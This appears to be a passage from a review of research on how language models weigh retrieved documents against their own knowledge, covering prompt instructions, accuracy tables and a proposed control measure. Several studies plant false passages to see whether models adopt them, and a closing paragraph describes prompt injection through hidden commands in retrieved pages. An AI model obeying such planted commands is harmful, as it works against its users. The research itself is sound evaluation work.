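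These rates are lower than GPT-4o's 60.8% in *ClashEval*, but they are not evidence that newer models resist false documents better. The standard prompt in *ClashEval* told the model to use the retrieved text, while the baseline prompt here invited it to disagree.

### Tasks that need the document, the model's knowledge or both

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) studied how the task affects whether a model should disagree with a retrieved document. To establish each model's own answer to a question, they first asked it several times, in different words, whether each candidate answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model always accepted one answer and rejected the others.

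The questions come from datasets in which real sources disagree, so the rival answer is usually plausible. For example, one source gives fishing as the main work in a village called Kodimunai, and another lists fields such as IT, medicine and education. The researchers also had GPT-4o write an implausible rival for each question. If a model's own answer is that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible rival is that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

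They put the same facts into five tasks:

| Task | What the prompt asks for | Right response when a passage contradicts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The sentence that answers the question | The passage's sentence |
| Document only | An answer without outside knowledge | The passage's answer |
| Knowledge only | An answer that ignores the passage | The model's answer |
| Document and knowledge | An answer combining the two | Both answers |
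| Retrieval | An answer from two passages that disagree | Both answers |

They tested GPT-5.2 and five open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Contradiction made little difference to extraction, which requires only copying.

On document-only tasks, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted the model's own knowledge than when the passage agreed with it. Sun, Bai and Dredze conclude that the model still uses its own knowledge when the prompt forbids it, and that scale and more mature tuning do not solve the problem. Part of the gap may simply come from misreading. A model that sometimes misreads can still answer from memory when the passage agrees with what it knows, but it would lose points when the passage disagrees, even if it never preferred its own answer.

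The paper calls this the largest such gap among its models, but its appendix shows a larger one for Qwen2.5-14B, whose score fell from 87.4% to 41.6%. The pattern is also less uniform than the paper describes. In a separate test of how forceful the prompt should be, Mistral-7B scored 44.8% on document-only tasks with agreeing passages and 57.5% with plausible contradictions, the opposite order. The questions also differed between models because each model had its own beliefs, and GPT-5.2 had 7,250 questions while OLMo2-7B had 177.

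In the knowledge-only test, the prompt told the model to ignore everything it was given and answer from its own belief. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that belief, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Plausible passages thus often overrode both the model's earlier answer and a direct instruction. Not every changed answer is a factual error, since a credible account of a disputed question may reasonably change someone's mind, but every one violates the prompt. This weakness may not come from tuning, because coherent false passages persuaded base and chat versions at similar rates in earlier tests.

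Models score higher on document-only tasks and lower on knowledge-only tasks when the passage includes an explanation of why the rival answer is right. With the explanation, Qwen2.5-14B's document-only score rose from 70.2% to 85.5%, and its knowledge-only score fell from 25.7% to 4.1%. Repeating the passage to the same length also improved document-only scores, but it lowered knowledge-only scores less than the explanation did.

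Models did worst when they had to report both answers. When they had to combine the passage with their own knowledge, each open model gave exactly the two expected answers on at most about 2% of questions with a plausible contradiction. On the retrieval task, which gives partial credit, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7% when the rival passage was plausible and 66.6% when it was not.

Models show the same weakness when they write longer reports. In *ConflictScore* (2026), GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B had to write three paragraphs about a topic from documents that contradicted one another. A detailed prompt to attribute claims, point out conflicts and avoid definite statements unless the sources agreed brought only modest gains, and the models still often committed to one side. The paper calls these results suggestive because they come from one subset of its benchmark.

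The same bias can affect the scoring of such tests. Sun, Bai and Dredze had GPT-4o grade free-text answers against a reference. In one case, the tested model gave the expected answer, that a person can treat toothache at home, but also repeated the passage's recommendation to use motor oil. GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous. GPT-4o's kappa with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. Lai and Huang used the same Gemini model to write their passages and judge the responses, although GPT-5.1 agreed with its judgments on 92% of a sample of 200 responses.

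### Telling the model which source to use

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, studied how far instructions could make chat models keep their own answers. They tested six models, from Qwen 2 7B to OpenAI's o1-preview, on facts each model had already recalled correctly. They measured the memorization ratio, as Zhang and colleagues did, so a higher figure means more answers from memory.

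When a neutral instruction told the models to combine the passage with their own knowledge, few other than o1-preview had a ratio above 10%. Telling them to use their own knowledge if they thought the passage conflicted with it almost doubled the ratio, but a model that started below 10% would still give the passage's answer in more than four fifths of the remaining cases. A third instruction, which made the models write down what they knew before answering, raised the ratio further. Most models then kept their own answer in over 60% of conflicts about common sense, but few reached 60% on scientific or factual questions.

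Instructions had a larger effect when the passage was merely irrelevant. GPT-4o replied "unknown" to 50.4% of one set of questions that it could answer, even though the neutral instruction told it to use its own knowledge. The rate fell to 13.5% with the second instruction and 0.5% with the third.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that training after the base model is responsible. They say instruction data train models to answer either from a supplied text or from memory, and seldom to combine the two. They did not test this explanation, and their comparison included no base versions.

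Another study asked whether models can switch between policies. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, wrote three instructions:

- **Document only.** Use the relevant information in the prompt even if it is incorrect, and reply "I don't know" if there is none.
- **Document first.** Use the relevant information even if it is incorrect, and fall back on memory if there is none.
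- **Memory first.** Use memory when certain of it, and the supplied information otherwise.

The tests covered chat versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, at 7 to 72 billion parameters, with passages that agreed with the known facts, contradicted them or had nothing to do with the question. No model exceeded 50% on the strictest measure, which counts a question only if the model answers correctly under every combination of the three instructions and three kinds of passage. A model that got each of the nine combinations right 90% of the time, independently, would score only 39%.

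On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, switching to the "document only" instruction from either of the other two had mixed effects when passages contradicted the known facts. It raised the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models by up to almost 20 points and lowered that of the Llama 3.1 models by up to 10.2. The instruction to report only what a document states also had mixed effects on the Tulu and OLMo models, helping the larger ones but not the final Tulu-3 8B. A prompt tested on one model may therefore not work on another.

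The "document only" instruction also hurt performance when the passage was right. Qwen2.5-7B scored up to 12.1 points lower on HotpotQA with this instruction than with the other two. In a sample of questions that the Qwen2.5 models missed only under this instruction, 84% to 98% of the wrong responses were "I don't know", although the answer was in the prompt.

The "memory first" scores are harder to interpret because a model that is unsure of a fact has to use the passage, so it can obey the instruction and still answer wrongly when the passage is false. The researchers screened for facts that every model knew, but mainly in their own synthetic questions and less clearly in the two public sets.

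### A prompt that asks the model to check

Asking a model to check a passage before using it seems a natural protection against false documents. Lai and Huang tested a prompt that told the model to judge the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or decline. Each cell gives the result for the baseline prompt, then for the checking prompt:

| Model and events | Planted answer given, false passage | Right answer given, true passage |
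|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, older events | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini, older events | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1, newer events | 92.0% → 91.2% | 86.9% → 78.0% |
| o4-mini, newer events | 80.5% → 94.2% | 86.2% → 83.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, newer events | 71.6% → 60.9% | 71.6% → 56.0% |

On the older events, both OpenAI models accepted more false passages and used true ones less. Most of the newly adopted false answers replaced answers that had been right with the baseline prompt (92.2% for GPT-5.1 and 72.4% for o4-mini). With true passages, nearly all the lost answers became refusals. A working check would have led the models to refuse when passages were false and answer when they were true.

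The checking prompt both asks for a check and ranks the passage above the model's knowledge. Lai and Huang separated these two instructions on 902 of the newer questions. Ranking the passage first, without a check, raised the rate of planted answers, and adding the check lowered it again in all five models tested. The ranking therefore seems to cause the increase. Another prompt warned that passages might mislead and told the model to put its own knowledge first. It restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the answers to older questions that the checking prompt had displaced, and changed accuracy on true passages by less than a point.

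### Control and the default

A user's control over the model is different from its default behaviour. Let f be the rate at which a model follows a passage that contradicts it. The default is f when the prompt does not rank the sources, and control is how far instructions can move it:

control = f(told to use the document) − f(told to use its own knowledge)

A model that ignores such instructions has a control of 0, and one that always obeys them has a control of 1. Tuning can change a model's default without changing its control. The fall in Llama-3.2-3B's context reliance rate on one-sentence falsehoods shows that its default changed, but not whether its control did.

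In *Task Matters*, correct answers always follow the passage on the document-only task and never follow it on the knowledge-only task, so control is at least the sum of the two scores minus 100%. For Qwen2.5-14B with plausible contradictions, that minimum is 70.2 + 25.7 − 100, or about −4 points. The true value is probably higher, since some wrong answers will have matched neither source, but the scores are consistent with the instruction having made almost no difference.

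Minder and colleagues trained models to obey such instructions, and those models got 85% to 95% right. If the two instructions were equally common, the same formula gives a control of at least 70 to 90 points. The contexts in that study were simpler than the passages in *Task Matters*, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Still, models of 7 to 9 billion parameters can learn this kind of control, and ordinary chat tuning does not seem to guarantee it.

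Some newer models respond strongly to the prompt. With the same questions and passages, the rate at which o4-mini gave planted answers about older events differed by 53 points between two prompts. The prompt therefore gives substantial control, but the one that raised the rate was one a careful developer might have written as a safeguard. Users also have to know beforehand which source to prioritize, and in most conflicts they do not. Instructions that leave the judgement to the model may serve them better. When Wu, Wu and Zou told GPT-4 to use reasonable judgement, it followed the text less often than when they told it to adhere strictly, and its reliance on the text fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose.

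All these tests concern claims in documents, but a retrieved page can also contain commands, such as a hidden line telling the model to ignore its user. Following such a command is a different mistake from accepting a false date. Sun, Bai and Dredze warn that methods for making models follow their context more closely could increase the risk of prompt injection, in which a model follows these commands. A developer who wants a model to report the claims in a page will usually not want it to follow the commands in it, and a context reliance rate does not measure that difference.

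It is still unknown whether tuning gave these models the ability to switch between documents and memory when instructed. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 have public base versions, so researchers could give the same document-first and memory-first instructions to both versions, with a few worked examples to help the base model with the format. If the base version also changed its answers, the ability would predate tuning. Minder and colleagues found a shared internal direction in base and chat models, which suggests that it does.
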